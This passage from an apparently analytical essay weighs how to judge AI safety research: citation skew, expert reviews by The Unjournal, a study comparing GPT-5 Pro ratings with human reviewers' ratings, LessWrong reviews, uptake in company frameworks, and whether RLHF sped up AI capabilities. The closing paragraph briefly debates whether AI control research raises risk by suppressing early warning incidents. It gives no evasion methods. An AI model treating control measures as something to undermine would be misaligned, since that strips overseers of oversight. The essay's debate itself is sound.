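In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This is weak evidence that safety research is better, because ETO's definition of safety includes subjects with large audiences, such as explainability. Riedel and Deibel found that papers on the edge of the field could dominate citation counts for the same reason, and they thought citations measured, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

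A small number of articles also get most of the citations. ETO lists 1,643 American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 that were in the top 10% by citations for their year. They make up 14% of American safety articles but have about 68% of the citations. American safety articles average 48 citations each, or about 18 without this group. An organisation's average can therefore depend on one or two famous papers.

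A paper can be cited many times without anyone having confirmed its result. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is very small, and only one person classified the papers. The test is also harsh, because others rarely have time to replicate a result before the paper reporting it is published. A fairer test would look for replications in later papers.

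Readers can learn more about quality from expert reviews. *The Unjournal* pays specialists, usually two per paper, to evaluate research that could matter for major global problems. They rate each paper from 0 to 100 on several criteria, state how uncertain they are and explain their judgement in a written report. *The Unjournal* publishes the ratings and reports, and the paper's authors can respond.

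One of the papers, a 2023 survey, found broad agreement among experts about what AI companies should do to make advanced AI safer. Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, report that both reviewers rated it highly. The reviewers also pointed out possible bias in who took part and the difference between supporting a practice in principle and putting it into effect. A citation count would have shown neither problem. The organisers announced the reviews two years after the survey came out, too late for early readers.

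Evidence on whether such ratings agree is limited. *Just Ask the Model*, a study conducted with The Unjournal and partly funded by SFF, compares the reviewers' ratings with those of GPT-5 Pro. It treats the human ratings as good but "noisy", since experts can disagree about the same paper. On several criteria, the model agreed with the reviewers almost as well as they agreed with one another. This may reflect disagreement among the reviewers as much as the model's ability. A related project, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, has 59 papers with human reviews, but its results may not apply to technical AI safety.

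LessWrong, a forum that publishes a lot of alignment research, holds an annual review in which users vote on posts about a year after publication, when they have had some time to see whether an idea was useful. The votes help assess work that citation counts miss, because Google Scholar doesn't count citations for forum posts. But the voters are users of the same forum, so a post can do well because its ideas are popular there.

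Agreement among experts or forum users doesn't show that their ratings predict which research people will use. An evaluator could test old ratings by checking whether companies or other research groups later used the highly rated papers more often.

### Use by companies and governments

Companies' own documents can show whether they use outside research. A system card, which a company publishes to describe a model and its safety tests, may cite a paper or report a score on an outside benchmark. A citation shows only that someone at the company knew about the paper. A score is stronger evidence because the company had to run the test to get it. The evidence is stronger still if the company's safety framework, its rules for handling dangerous models, requires extra safeguards at a certain score, because the test can then affect a decision.

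Silva reports that most companies' frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The conference project found only three papers on biological risks and 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities in general, compared with 657 on interpretability. The subjects with the most papers are therefore not necessarily the most important ones in companies' frameworks. Work on biological weapons may appear mainly in reports or remain confidential, so a donor who relied on paper counts would probably undervalue it.

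Even a close match between research and a company's rules wouldn't show that the research had shaped those rules. Silva argues that companies' frameworks determine which tests people build, and that these tests affect which research gets funded and published. Company staff also help write many safety papers. If a company uses a method that its own researchers helped develop, that is weak evidence that outsiders find it useful.

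Standards and laws are even harder to trace to a particular paper, because a campaigner and a researcher could both claim credit for the same law. Silva cites US federal guidance and measures in California and New York as signs that policy has shifted towards catastrophic risks, but attributes the shift to political influence and money.

Even for Cybench, the Stanford benchmark for cyberattacks, the link from Open Philanthropy's grant to the benchmark is an inference, and any effect of the scores on what companies and governments do is an assumption. An acknowledgement in the paper could confirm that the grant paid for some of the work, and a company could explain which safeguards it added because of a Cybench score.

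### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Wide use can also be a bad sign if a safety method helps companies build more powerful AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. It is one of the field's most successful methods by citations or adoption, but critics argue that it made AI more profitable and sped up the race to build dangerous systems.

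Defenders reply that the safety researchers did little to speed up AI development, because companies wanted useful products and would soon have found a similar method anyway. They add that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could develop better ways to supervise advanced models.

If the first part of this reply is right and companies would soon have developed the method anyway, safety researchers also deserve less credit for its benefits. The second part is stronger because it concerns a benefit that companies might not have pursued themselves. But it depends on whether the early work led to better supervision, and counting the companies that adopted the method can't show that.

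The issue affects a large part of the field. The conference project counts 457 papers on training models to be aligned, more than on any other subject except interpretability. The Shallow Review estimates that over 500 full-time staff work on improving models' outputs in this way, mostly at the companies' expense. Riedel and Deibel's rule would exclude much of this work because companies have commercial reasons to do it. Donors could use the same rule to avoid paying for research that companies would fund themselves, but they would have to guess which research that is.

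Research can also do harm without making AI more capable. One commenter on the Shallow Review thought control research was probably increasing the risk of disaster by making early warnings less likely. If a company prevents the small incidents that would have alarmed the public or the government, it may have less reason to slow down before a large one. Supporters of control could reply that preventing incidents is the purpose of the research, and that nobody can be sure the first serious one will be small.
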